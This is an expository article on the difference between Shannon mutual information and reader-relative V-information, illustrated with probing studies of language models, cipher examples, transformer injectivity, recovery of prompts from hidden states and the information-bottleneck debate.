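# Information and decodability: does a representation contain what only some readouts can extract?

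## What is the difference between holding information and making it readable?

A representation is the internal state that a system computes from an input, usually a list of numbers called a vector of activations. A language model computes new representations at each of its layers. Training a neural network produces these vectors without anyone deciding what each number should stand for. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned therefore ask what its representations contain, such as the grammatical role of a word or the position of a piece on a chessboard.

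A vector can fix a quantity completely, so that only one value is compatible with it, even if calculating that value would take longer than any computer could run. Under information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, the vector fully contains the quantity, but a reader with an ordinary computer can't extract any of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued that asking how much a representation encodes is naturally a question about Shannon's measure of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed V-information, which counts only what a reader with stated limits can extract.

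### How a probing experiment works

A readout is any function that predicts some quantity from a representation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with probes, which are readouts that an experimenter trains on labelled examples while the network under study stays fixed.

The experimenter takes a network already trained for another purpose, freezes its weights, runs labelled inputs through it and stores the activations. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses Glot500, a multilingual language model with 12 layers. At each layer, the study averages the vectors of a sentence's tokens (the word pieces on which the model operates) into a single vector of 768 numbers. The probe then receives only these vectors and the labels, not the text.

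The study trained its probes on 70% of the examples, used a 15% validation set to choose settings and tested the probes on the remaining 15%. Each combination of layer and task had its own probe, which for classification was a small neural network with two layers and 384 hidden units. The test score is the one that counts, because a probe can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

On one classification task, the best English and Russian probes both scored 97.3, reading from layers 5 and 11 respectively. The best Arabic probe scored 85.7, while a classifier that used only weighted word counts of the text scored 97.4. The words of an Arabic question therefore carried enough information to predict the label, but the probe recovered less of it from the network's vectors. The score alone doesn't show whether the network discarded some of that information or kept all of it in a form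 that this probe could not learn to read from this many examples.

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, points out that a probing score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the original network and the data behind it. The score is also a proxy, so it is open to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people optimise for it. Researchers have nonetheless drawn different conclusions from the same sort of score. Belinkov found them describing a good score as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. Interpretations of low scores also varied. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the information was absent from the hidden state. Adi and colleagues said much the same, but added that the information might instead be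 present and not encoded in a useful way.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon's theory gives one of these readings an exact form. Let Y be the quantity of interest, taking the value y with probability p(y). Its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

the average uncertainty about Y in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right. A string of 128 fair coin tosses has 128 bits.

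Now suppose that someone observes another variable X, such as a representation. For each value x there is a new distribution over Y, with its own entropy H(Y | X = x), and the conditional entropy is the average of these:

H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x).

Mutual information is the amount by which the observation lowers the uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. If Y has finitely many values, it reaches its maximum, the entropy H(Y), when X determines Y.

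Pimentel and colleagues applied this to parts of speech. In their English data, with 16 possible tags, a word's tag had an entropy of about 3.61 bits. After they trained a probe on vectors from BERT, a language model, about 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained. Leaving sampling error aside, the vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag, because a better probe could only reduce the remaining uncertainty. This is why Belinkov describes training a probe as estimating mutual information. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) repeats this description almost word for word.

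None of these formulas includes a term for the reader. They use the true probability of y given x, however much computation it takes to work out. Xu and colleagues make the same point by describing entropy as a measure of how well a gambler could predict Y, where the standard definition lets the gambler use prediction schemes of any complexity.

The indifference to labour has a famous consequence, the data-processing inequality. For any function t,

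I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Anyone who has X can compute t(X), so they can make any prediction that someone could make from t(X). Processing X can discard information about Y, but it can't add any, because X is its only input.

If t is reversible, the two sides are equal, because anyone who has t(X) can recover X. In a network where each layer is a fixed function of the one before, information about a label therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues accept the theorem but question its use here. They argue that it limits what a communication channel can transmit, but that people train networks because the later features make prediction easier than the raw pixels do.

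### The same message under two ciphers

Both quantities are easy to state in an example from cryptography. If a 128-bit message M is equally likely to be any of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities, its entropy H(M) is 128 bits.

Encrypt it first with a one-time pad. Sender and receiver share a secret key K, also 128 random bits, and use it only once. The sender transmits C = M ⊕ K, where ⊕ means flipping each message bit whose key bit is 1. An eavesdropper who intercepts C can reconcile it with any message whatever. For each candidate m there is exactly one key, m ⊕ C, that would have produced this ciphertext, and all keys were equally likely. Every candidate keeps the probability it had before, 2⁻¹²⁸. So H(M | C) = 128, and

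I(M; C) = 128 − 128 = 0 bits.

Shannon called this condition perfect secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Lecture notes from Boston University define it as the requirement that each message's probability be the same before and after the interception. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the eavesdropper, who can generate every possible answer but has no reason to prefer one.

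Now encrypt the same message with a public-key scheme. The receiver publishes a key with which anyone can encrypt and keeps a private key for decrypting. The sender mixes fresh random bits, the padding, into the message before encrypting, so that one message has an enormous number of possible ciphertexts. No ciphertext belongs to two messages, however, since otherwise the receiver could not decrypt reliably. Together, the ciphertext and the public key therefore determine M. Writing P for the public key, H(M | C, P) = 0, and

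I(M; C | P) = 128 − 0 = 128 bits.

The condition on the public key matters because a ciphertext alone might fit different messages under different keys. An eavesdropper with the public key and unlimited time could encrypt every message with every possible padding until one result matched C.

Cryptographers believe that an eavesdropper with limited time can learn nothing useful from a well-encrypted message. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) made this belief precise. Its scheme randomizes each bit separately instead of padding the whole message. Let n be the product of two large secret primes. To send a 1, the sender picks a random perfect square modulo n; to send a 0, a random non-square of a kind that easy tests cannot distinguish from the squares. Anyone who knows the two primes can quickly tell squares from non-squares, but nobody has published an efficient way for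 an ordinary computer to do it without them.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that if this sorting problem is as hard as it looks, an eavesdropper with polynomially bounded resources (roughly, computing time that does not explode as the key grows) can guess any property of the message only negligibly better with the ciphertext than without it. They called this semantic security and presented it as a bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy. Ciphertexts from the two ciphers are equally useless to such an eavesdropper, even though one cipher leaves 0 bits of mutual information between message and ciphertext and the other leaves all 128.

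The 128 bits must be there because decoding is unique, whether or not the underlying problem is hard. The claim that no feasible reader can extract them is a conjecture, because nobody has proved that the problem is hard. A large quantum computer would break schemes that depend on factoring, which would change what eavesdroppers can extract but not the mutual information.

The padding is essential to the example. Without it, encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same message always gives the same ciphertext, so anyone can encrypt a guess and compare. A course page from Stony Brook University describes the extreme case, in which an adversary knows that the message is one of two possibilities and only has to encrypt both. Finding a four-digit PIN would take at most 10,000 attempts. Guessing 128 random bits is infeasible, since the full search would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion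 attempts a second, but an unpadded message of that length can sometimes be recovered without guessing. RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, raises the message to a fixed power modulo n. If the power is 3 and n has 2,048 bits, the cube of a 128-bit message is smaller than n, so the modulus has no effect and an ordinary cube root recovers the message.

Deterministic encryption schemes also leak partial information. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared them to a handkerchief over the face. Onlookers will still recognise their mother or a close friend behind it, and can note the height and hair colour of people they cannot identify.

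### Four things that "contains" can mean

The eavesdropper and the holder of the private key receive the same ciphertext, and only one of them can read it. Whether the ciphertext "contains the message" depends on which of several claims the speaker has in mind. When someone says that a representation contains Y, the claim may be any of these:

- The representation determines Y. Only one value of Y is compatible with the vector, so the conditional entropy is zero. (A weaker version asks only that the mutual information be above zero.)
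- A stated reader can extract Y. Some readout that this reader can find and run predicts Y well on new inputs.
- The network uses Y. Its later computation depends on Y as the representation encodes it, so that altering that encoding would change what the network does.
- The system knows Y, in whatever sense of "know" we would apply to a person or would be willing to extend to a machine.

If a probe reliably predicts Y better than the best guess that ignores the vector, the vector and Y have mutual information. The padded ciphertext shows that mutual information does not guarantee a probe will succeed. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information, either. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained networks on data where a chosen property took the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes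 could still learn to predict it from the representations. It is also doubtful that use implies knowledge. The pupil contracts in bright light, so the reflex uses the light level, but few people would say that the reflex knows how bright the room is.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A proof can establish that a representation determines Y. A probe's score on held-out data is evidence about whether readers like that probe can extract Y. Showing that the network uses Y requires intervening on the network. What would show that the network knows Y is partly a philosophical question, because people disagree about what knowing requires.

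The dispute is about which of these claims the word "information" should express, and in the cipher example it is only about wording. Xu and colleagues open with the example of encrypted messages and accept that the mutual information is high. Pimentel and colleagues, who want "information" to mean mutual information, accept that one representation may make the same syntax easier to extract than another. They urge researchers to define that ease rigorously but do not offer a definition themselves.

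## What follows if information means mutual information?

If "information" means mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend, an experimenter should always prefer the probe with the best score, however complicated it is. This gives probing a precise purpose. But the definition also implies, under a mild assumption, that a language model's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text that went into the model, which makes it hard to see why anyone would probe them.

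### Why the best-scoring probe gives the best estimate

Let Y be the label and R the representation. A probe assigns a probability q(y | r) to each possible label. Its cross-entropy is the average number of bits by which the correct label surprises it:

H_q(Y | R) = −E[log₂ q(Y | R)],

where E is the average over the true distribution of labels and representations. Multiplying and dividing by the true probability p(Y | R) inside the logarithm splits this into two terms:

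H_q(Y | R) = H(Y | R) + E[log₂ (p(Y | R) / q(Y | R))].

The first term is the conditional entropy, which is the same for every probe. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the conditional entropy, so

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R).

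Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. The 3.38 bits given earlier for English parts of speech are such a bound. A weaker probe that left 0.40 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.23 would have given 3.21 bits, which is also a valid bound (sampling error aside) but a looser one.

Researchers had usually advised against powerful probes because they worried that such a probe might succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks to detect this. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. To learn the task from R, a probe has to find the statistical relation between R and Y, and mutual information measures the strength of that relation. Memorising the training examples does not inflate the estimate if the experimenter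 computes the cross-entropy on new examples.

### A sentence and its embeddings

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about a linguistic label than the sentence does. To show that they don't contain less, Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, produce the same vector. They consider a repeated vector infinitesimally unlikely because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. They set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

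If the assumption holds, BERT has an inverse that maps the vectors back to the sentence. Applying the inequality twice gives

I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Y; S).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The proof uses no fact about BERT except uniqueness, and it works for any label. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, looking for syntax in a sentence's embeddings is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. A perfect probe would teach us only about the language, not the network.

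They nevertheless ran an experiment to measure how much a word's context adds to the word itself. Their control function c identifies the word from its contextual embedding and returns a fixed vector for that word, such as one from fastText, a standard set of word embeddings. The gain from context is I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)), which can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality.

Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The probes predicted either parts of speech or dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. The table gives the estimated gains over fastText as percentages of each label's entropy.

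| Language | Part of speech | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| Czech | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| English | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | −0.8 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | −3.5 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Turkish | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 2.8 | 8.0 |

For parts of speech, BERT outperformed the word-level control in only five of the eleven languages. Most words are unambiguous enough that context adds little. For dependency labels, BERT outperformed the control in all eleven, but by at most about 12% of the label's entropy. In English, that entropy is 4.48 bits, and the remaining uncertainty fell from 1.00 bit with the control to 0.45 with BERT.

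The negative estimates are the most instructive, because the true gain can't be negative. In Turkish, the probe on BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the probe on fastText's left 0.23. BERT's vector determines the word (on the uniqueness assumption), and the word determines fastText's vector, so an ideal readout of BERT's vectors would do at least as well as the fastText probe. The BERT probe didn't learn to do this from about 38,000 training words. The Turkish experiment therefore partly measured how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector.

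Pimentel and colleagues cite such results to support their call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. They warn that counting a probe's layers won't provide one, since a network with a single hidden layer can approximate almost any function if it is wide enough.

### From an assumption to a theorem

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the uniqueness assumption. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, such as GPT models, in which a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. It doesn't cover BERT, where a token's state also depends on later tokens.

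A transformer could be injective on prompts even though layer normalisation, one of its standard operations, can rescale two different vectors into the same one. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to some maximum length, so there are only finitely many prompts to place in a continuous space.

The proof fixes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the network's weights θ as the variable. Let r(s; θ) be the final state at the last token, and define

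h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. The components of a transformer are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes each of them near any point, and so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. (A curve on a sheet of paper has measure zero in this sense, because it has no area.) To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If their last tokens differ, weights that pass the last token's embedding straight through will do. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the end.

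The set of weights at which this pair collides therefore has measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs, so the set of weights at which some pair collides also has measure zero. Standard initialisation draws the weights from a continuous distribution, so the probability of a collision at initialisation is zero.

The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps, given a continuous initial distribution of weights and step sizes between 0 and 1. A step of gradient descent, θ → θ − η∇L(θ), is also a real-analytic map, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is locally reversible outside a set of measure zero. It can therefore stretch and bend regions of weight space but can't flatten them, so weights with a continuous distribution before the step still have one after it. An engineer could build a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two words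 in the vocabulary the same embedding.

Later work has extended the result. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, treats each layer separately, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adapts the proof to a model's next-token probabilities. Von Strauss also lists practices that the theory does not cover, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates. Both are common in training large models, so the theorem gives strong reason to expect that those models are injective but does not quite guarantee it.

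Searches for collisions have supported it. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and a mixed corpus, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. No pair came within 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every word in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. A complete search is infeasible, but a collision seemed most likely among these extended prompts.

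The theorem also holds before training. A transformer with random weights can't complete a sentence, but it almost surely keeps all the information in its prompt, and the same network almost surely still does after training has made it fluent. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or an early layer from a late one, so it can't explain why the trained network's states are more useful.

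### Recovering the prompt

Injectivity means that only one prompt fits a given state, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which works much like the attack on deterministic encryption. It tries candidate inputs, runs them through the model and compares the results with the given state.

The attacker needs the model's weights and its hidden states at every position in some known layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries tokens until one reproduces that state. With the first token fixed, the state at the second position depends only on the second token, so the attacker can find it, and each later token, the same way. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, this takes at most T × |V| trials. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 (vocabulary 50,257) takes at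 most about a million. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. A tenth of the prompts were random strings. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took more than an hour. HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method for finding approximate prompts, recovered none.

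This approach does not work if the attacker has only the last state. The theorem still implies that only one prompt fits, but the attacker can no longer check one token at a time, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a language model and trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from the final layer's vector for the last token. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the decoder identified 34.8% of tokens in 16-token inputs, 11.2% at 64 tokens and 5.3% at 512. For a small transformer that Badger trained to predict the next token, the figure at 512 tokens was 5.0%, compared with 4.7% for an untrained one. Some of the correct tokens may be no more than guesses at common words.

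Badger trained a transformer of the same size to reproduce its input, then froze it and trained a fresh decoder on its vectors. That decoder recovered 33.5% of 512 tokens, so the problem was not simply a weak decoder. Next-token training seems to leave the earlier text in a form that is much harder to read back.

Badger concludes that language model embeddings contain "relatively little input information", whereas Nikolaou and colleagues hold that the states preserve all of it. This part of the disagreement is about wording. Badger grants that language models are invertible in principle over any finite set of inputs, but he counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse within a limit he sets at about 24 hours on an H100 processor. His numbers are therefore evidence about whether the inverse can be found within that limit.

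Even with states at every position, the rate of recovery depends on the method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover ten-token prompts from GPT-2 Small. They adjusted a continuous vector until it reproduced the target state, and only then looked for nearby real tokens. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 optimisation steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. On the 100 prompts they used to compare the methods, SIPIT recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, while their most accurate setting took about 30.

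The attackers' errors fell mainly on "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These common words have embeddings that lie close together, so a small inaccuracy leads to the wrong word. Names, technical terms and digits have more isolated embeddings and were easier to recover, which is a privacy risk. The mutual information was the same for the 66.9% and 97.5% results, because the attackers read the same kind of states from the same model and only put more effort into the second.

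### Rounding and noise

The theorem treats weights and states as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. The weights a computer can hold therefore form a finite set, which has measure zero, so an argument that ignores sets of measure zero doesn't, strictly speaking, apply to them.

Some long prompts must share a final state, because there are more possible prompts than states. Llama-3.1-8B's final state consists of 4,096 numbers, usually of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits, and the model accepts prompts many times longer. Almost all possible prompts this long are gibberish, and nobody is likely to come across two with the same state by accident. The equality between text and state is therefore an excellent approximation for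 ordinary prompts, though it does not hold exactly for all prompts.

Coarser rounding can matter more, depending on whether the weights or the states are rounded. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest distances between final states grew. SIPIT still recovered every token in 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, but its states can still take very many values. Von Strauss rounded the states. He saw no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers, because the rounding merges nearby vectors. He also found that for the hardest pairs of prompts, the distance between states divided by the number of differing tokens shrank as prompts grew longer.

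Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT recovers the exact prompt as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position. Larger errors can make one token's state look like another's. If the errors are random, they reduce the mutual information itself, and no readout can recover the lost information.

### An earlier dispute about compression

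Researchers had already run into this problem in an argument, now mainly of historical interest, that began with *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes, and tracked the mutual information of each layer L with the input X and with the label Y. They reported a short phase in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a much longer one in which they lost information about the input. They believed this compression largely explained how deep networks can avoid overfitting.

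To estimate mutual information, they divided the range of each neuron's output, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. The neurons in their networks used the hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out at both ends. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) report in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that Saxe and colleagues (2018) found no compression phase in networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative inputs with zero and doesn't flatten out at the top. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) recounts that the original authors rejected their critics' estimation method. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) then argued that fixed bins underestimate compression, and reported more compression in ReLU networks when the bins adapt to the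 activity.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the quantity under discussion could not have moved at all in the original networks. The hyperbolic tangent always increases, so for all but a measure-zero set of weights, different patterns produce different states. This is injectivity again, in a simpler network. With 4,096 equally likely patterns,

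I(X; L) = H(X) = log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits

before, during and after training. Had the inputs been continuous, it would have been infinite throughout.

The estimates fell because binning merges different values. If two patterns give a neuron the values 0.41 and 0.45, both are in the same one of the 30 intervals and count as identical, although the next layer receives two different numbers. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimated curves converged on the constant.

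The binned estimates had nevertheless tracked how inputs cluster. During training, inputs of the same class move closer together in a layer's space and end up sharing bins. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron so that the mutual information could change as this happened. The noise did little harm on a handwritten digit recognition task, where networks made an average of 50 errors without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 51 with 0.1. In the noisy networks, mutual information sometimes fell during training, and its changes followed the clustering. Networks without noise also clustered their inputs. The 2017 experiment therefore still holds as a finding about geometry, although Goldfeld and colleagues also presented evidence that compression may not cause good generalisation.

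Their account has since become widely accepted. Schwartz-Ziv reports it in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), and the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimation of I(X; L) in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile". Networks that actually compute at low precision are an exception. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that their states are discrete, so one can calculate the mutual information exactly, and it need not be constant.

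Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had identified the underlying difficulty that, for a deterministic rule, mutual information is insensitive to the complexity of the function. Randomly shuffling the input patterns can turn a rule that a single neuron could compute into one that only a lookup table can reproduce, but if the patterns are equally likely, the label's mutual information with the input stays the same. They proposed adding noise to make the measure sensitive to how far each pattern lies from the boundary between classes.

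Spiridonov and colleagues instead measure what a specified decoder can recover. In nine image-recognition networks, they tried to reconstruct the small patch of input that each convolutional filter reads, using a linear function of the layer's output. In seven of the networks, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only filters wider than one pixel. ReLU permanently discards some information, but in narrow layers a larger decoder recovered more than the linear one. They therefore treat the scores as lower bounds that depend on the decoder, not as estimates of Shannon information.

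### What Shannon's measure is still good for

The inequality that makes every probe a lower bound also means that no readout can reduce its average surprise about Y by more than I(Y; R) bits, compared with the best prediction that ignores R. If the mutual information is zero, no present or future readout can do better than that prediction. A hospital that wants to publish vectors without revealing diagnoses would like such a guarantee, because an attacker may have better tools in ten years.

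A failed probe can't guarantee that a representation contains little or no information about a property, because it gives only a weak lower bound on the mutual information. That guarantee requires a proof about the process that produced the vectors. In the one-time pad, for example, the random key makes the mutual information between the message and the ciphertext zero. Adding sufficiently strong random noise to a representation can bring the mutual information close to zero.

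Mutual information also does not depend on what reads the representation. Two laboratories using different probes are estimating the same number, and if their lower bounds differ, the higher one is closer, apart from sampling error. If the network gives every input its own state, a low probing score must be due to the probe, the training data or the form in which the network holds the information, rather than to missing information.

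The same strictness makes mutual information a poor guide to harm on its own. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores or transmits hidden states is effectively handling its users' text, and should have the same data-protection duties. Injectivity alone doesn't establish this, because a well-encrypted file also determines the text, and few people would mind a stranger having one without the key. SIPIT is stronger evidence, since it lets anyone with the weights and the hidden states at every position recover the text in seconds or minutes.

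## How can information be defined relative to a reader?

Conditional entropy is the lowest average surprise that any readout can achieve, however much computation it needs. Xu and colleagues kept this idea but allowed only the readouts that a particular reader can use, a set called the readout family, V. It might contain every linear classifier, every neural network of a certain shape, or every program that finishes within a time limit. V-information is how much a representation lowers the reader's uncertainty when the reader can choose only from V.

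### The definition

Each readout f in V takes a representation x and returns a probability f[x](y) for every possible value y. It must also return probabilities when it receives no representation at all, and f[∅] stands for that answer. This gives two entropies, one without the representation and one with it:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)],

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)].

E is the average over the true distribution. The infimum, "inf", runs over all f in V, and is the value that the best readouts either reach or come arbitrarily close to. V-information is the difference:

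I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every function, the best readout gives the true probabilities. Both terms then equal Shannon's entropies, so V-information equals mutual information.

### A bit that a linear readout can't extract

Let a and b be two fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. Let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. This function is called exclusive or, written Y = a XOR b.

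| a | b | ab | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair (a, b) determines Y, and Y is itself a fair bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

Now suppose the reader can use only log-linear readouts, the kind that logistic regression fits. Such a readout computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and assigns Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). To predict Y well, it must give low scores to the first and last rows of the table and high scores to the middle two. The first and last rows score c and c + w₁ + w₂, and the middle rows score c + w₂ and c + w₁. Each pair adds up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, so the middle scores can't both be higher than the other two.

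No log-linear readout can therefore do better than guessing. The surprise is log₂(1 + eᵗ), where t = s when Y = 0 and t = −s when Y = 1. This function is convex (it curves upwards), so its average over the four rows is at least its value at the average of t. The scores cancel, so t averages zero and the average surprise is at least log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. The best log-linear readout reaches this minimum by setting every weight to zero, which assigns a probability of 50% each time. So H_V(Y) = 1, H_V(Y | a, b) = 1, and the V-information is 0 bits.

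Next, add the product ab to the representation as a third coordinate. The mutual information is still 1 bit, since the pair already determined Y. But the table shows that

Y = a + b − 2ab,

which is linear in the three coordinates. A log-linear readout can now use the score s = k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1), which equals k when Y = 1 and −k when Y = 0. Its average surprise is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ), or about 0.01 bits for k = 5. Larger values of k bring it as close to zero as one likes, though never exactly to zero, which is why the definition needs an infimum. The V-information has risen from 0 bits to 1.

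### Freedom to ignore the input

Xu and colleagues place one condition, optional ignorance, on V. If some readout in V can output a probability distribution P, then V must also contain a readout that outputs P for every representation and for the empty input. Log-linear readouts meet this condition because, when the weights are set to zero, the output depends only on the constant c.

Without this condition, V-information could be negative. Suppose the reader had to give *a* a weight of at least 1 whenever it received the pair. The best such readout has an average surprise of about 1.045 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reader who sees nothing. The pair would then carry about −0.045 bits, because the reader could not ignore it.

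An irrelevant input could also appear informative. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, so its entropy is about 0.47 bits. If the readouts could assign heads only a 50% probability without an input but any probability with one, an irrelevant input such as last week's weather would seem to provide 0.53 bits about the coin. Xu and colleagues prove that with optional ignorance, V-information is never negative and is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

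### Linear regression as a special case

A familiar statistic turns out to be a kind of V-information. Suppose that Y is a number and that each readout predicts a normal distribution with variance ½, centred on a linear function φ(x). Measured with natural logarithms, in units called nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the surprise is the squared error (y − φ(x))² plus a constant. Without the representation, the best readout centres its distribution on the mean, and its average squared error is the variance of Y. The constants cancel, leaving

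I_V(X → Y) = Var(Y) − (smallest mean squared error) = R² × Var(Y),

where R² is the share of variance that the regression explains. For several outputs, the variance becomes the sum of their variances.

In the coin example, R² is 0 for (a, b) and 1 for (a, b, ab), matching the log-linear result. The variance factor can mislead, however, because it depends on how Y is coded. With Y coded as 0 or 1, the three coordinates carry 0.25 nats. With Y coded as 0 or 10, they carry 25 nats, or 36 bits, even though Y still has only one bit of entropy. A bell curve of fixed width fits two distant values badly, so H_V(Y) is far too high and can drop by much more than one bit once the coordinates are known. V-information can't exceed mutual information if V can match the overall distribution of Y, as log-linear classifiers can. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which tests whether text improves numerical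 forecasts, avoids the problem of units by using R² itself. It measures how much R² changes when a linear forecast based on past values also receives a vector computed from the text.

### How processing creates usable information

Computing ab from a and b added a bit of usable information, even though processing can't add any information under the data-processing inequality. Both are true because the proof of the inequality relies on a step that the log-linear reader can't perform.

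Let t be the processing step that turns (a, b) into (a, b, ab). The proof assumes that anyone who has x can compute t(x) and then apply any readout f to the result. The log-linear reader can use f(a, b, ab) = a + b − 2ab, but it can't compute t, because no log-linear readout of (a, b) multiplies a by b.

The data processing inequality still holds for V-information when the reader could have done the processing itself. If the function f(t(x)) is in V for every f in V, then applying t can't raise the V-information. For example, rotating or stretching a representation can't increase what linear readouts extract from it.

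Xu and colleagues defend feature learning on the same basis, since a network's layers do processing that a simple reader couldn't do alone.

### Why the direction matters

V-information can depend on direction, unlike mutual information, which is 1 bit between the pair (a, b) and Y either way. A log-linear reader gets 0 bits about Y from the pair, but it can get 1 bit about the pair from Y. To predict the pair, it scores each of the four possible pairs with a separate linear function of Y and converts the scores to probabilities. It can split nearly all the probability evenly between (0, 0) and (1, 1) when Y = 0, and between (0, 1) and (1, 0) when Y = 1. This reduces the uncertainty about the pair from 2 bits to 1.

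Xu and colleagues give cryptography's one-way functions as an extreme case. Computing h(x) from x is quick for such a function h, but nobody is believed to have a feasible way to recover x from h(x). They add that some methods for discovering causes rely on a similar asymmetry, because it is often easier to predict an effect from its cause than a cause from its effect.

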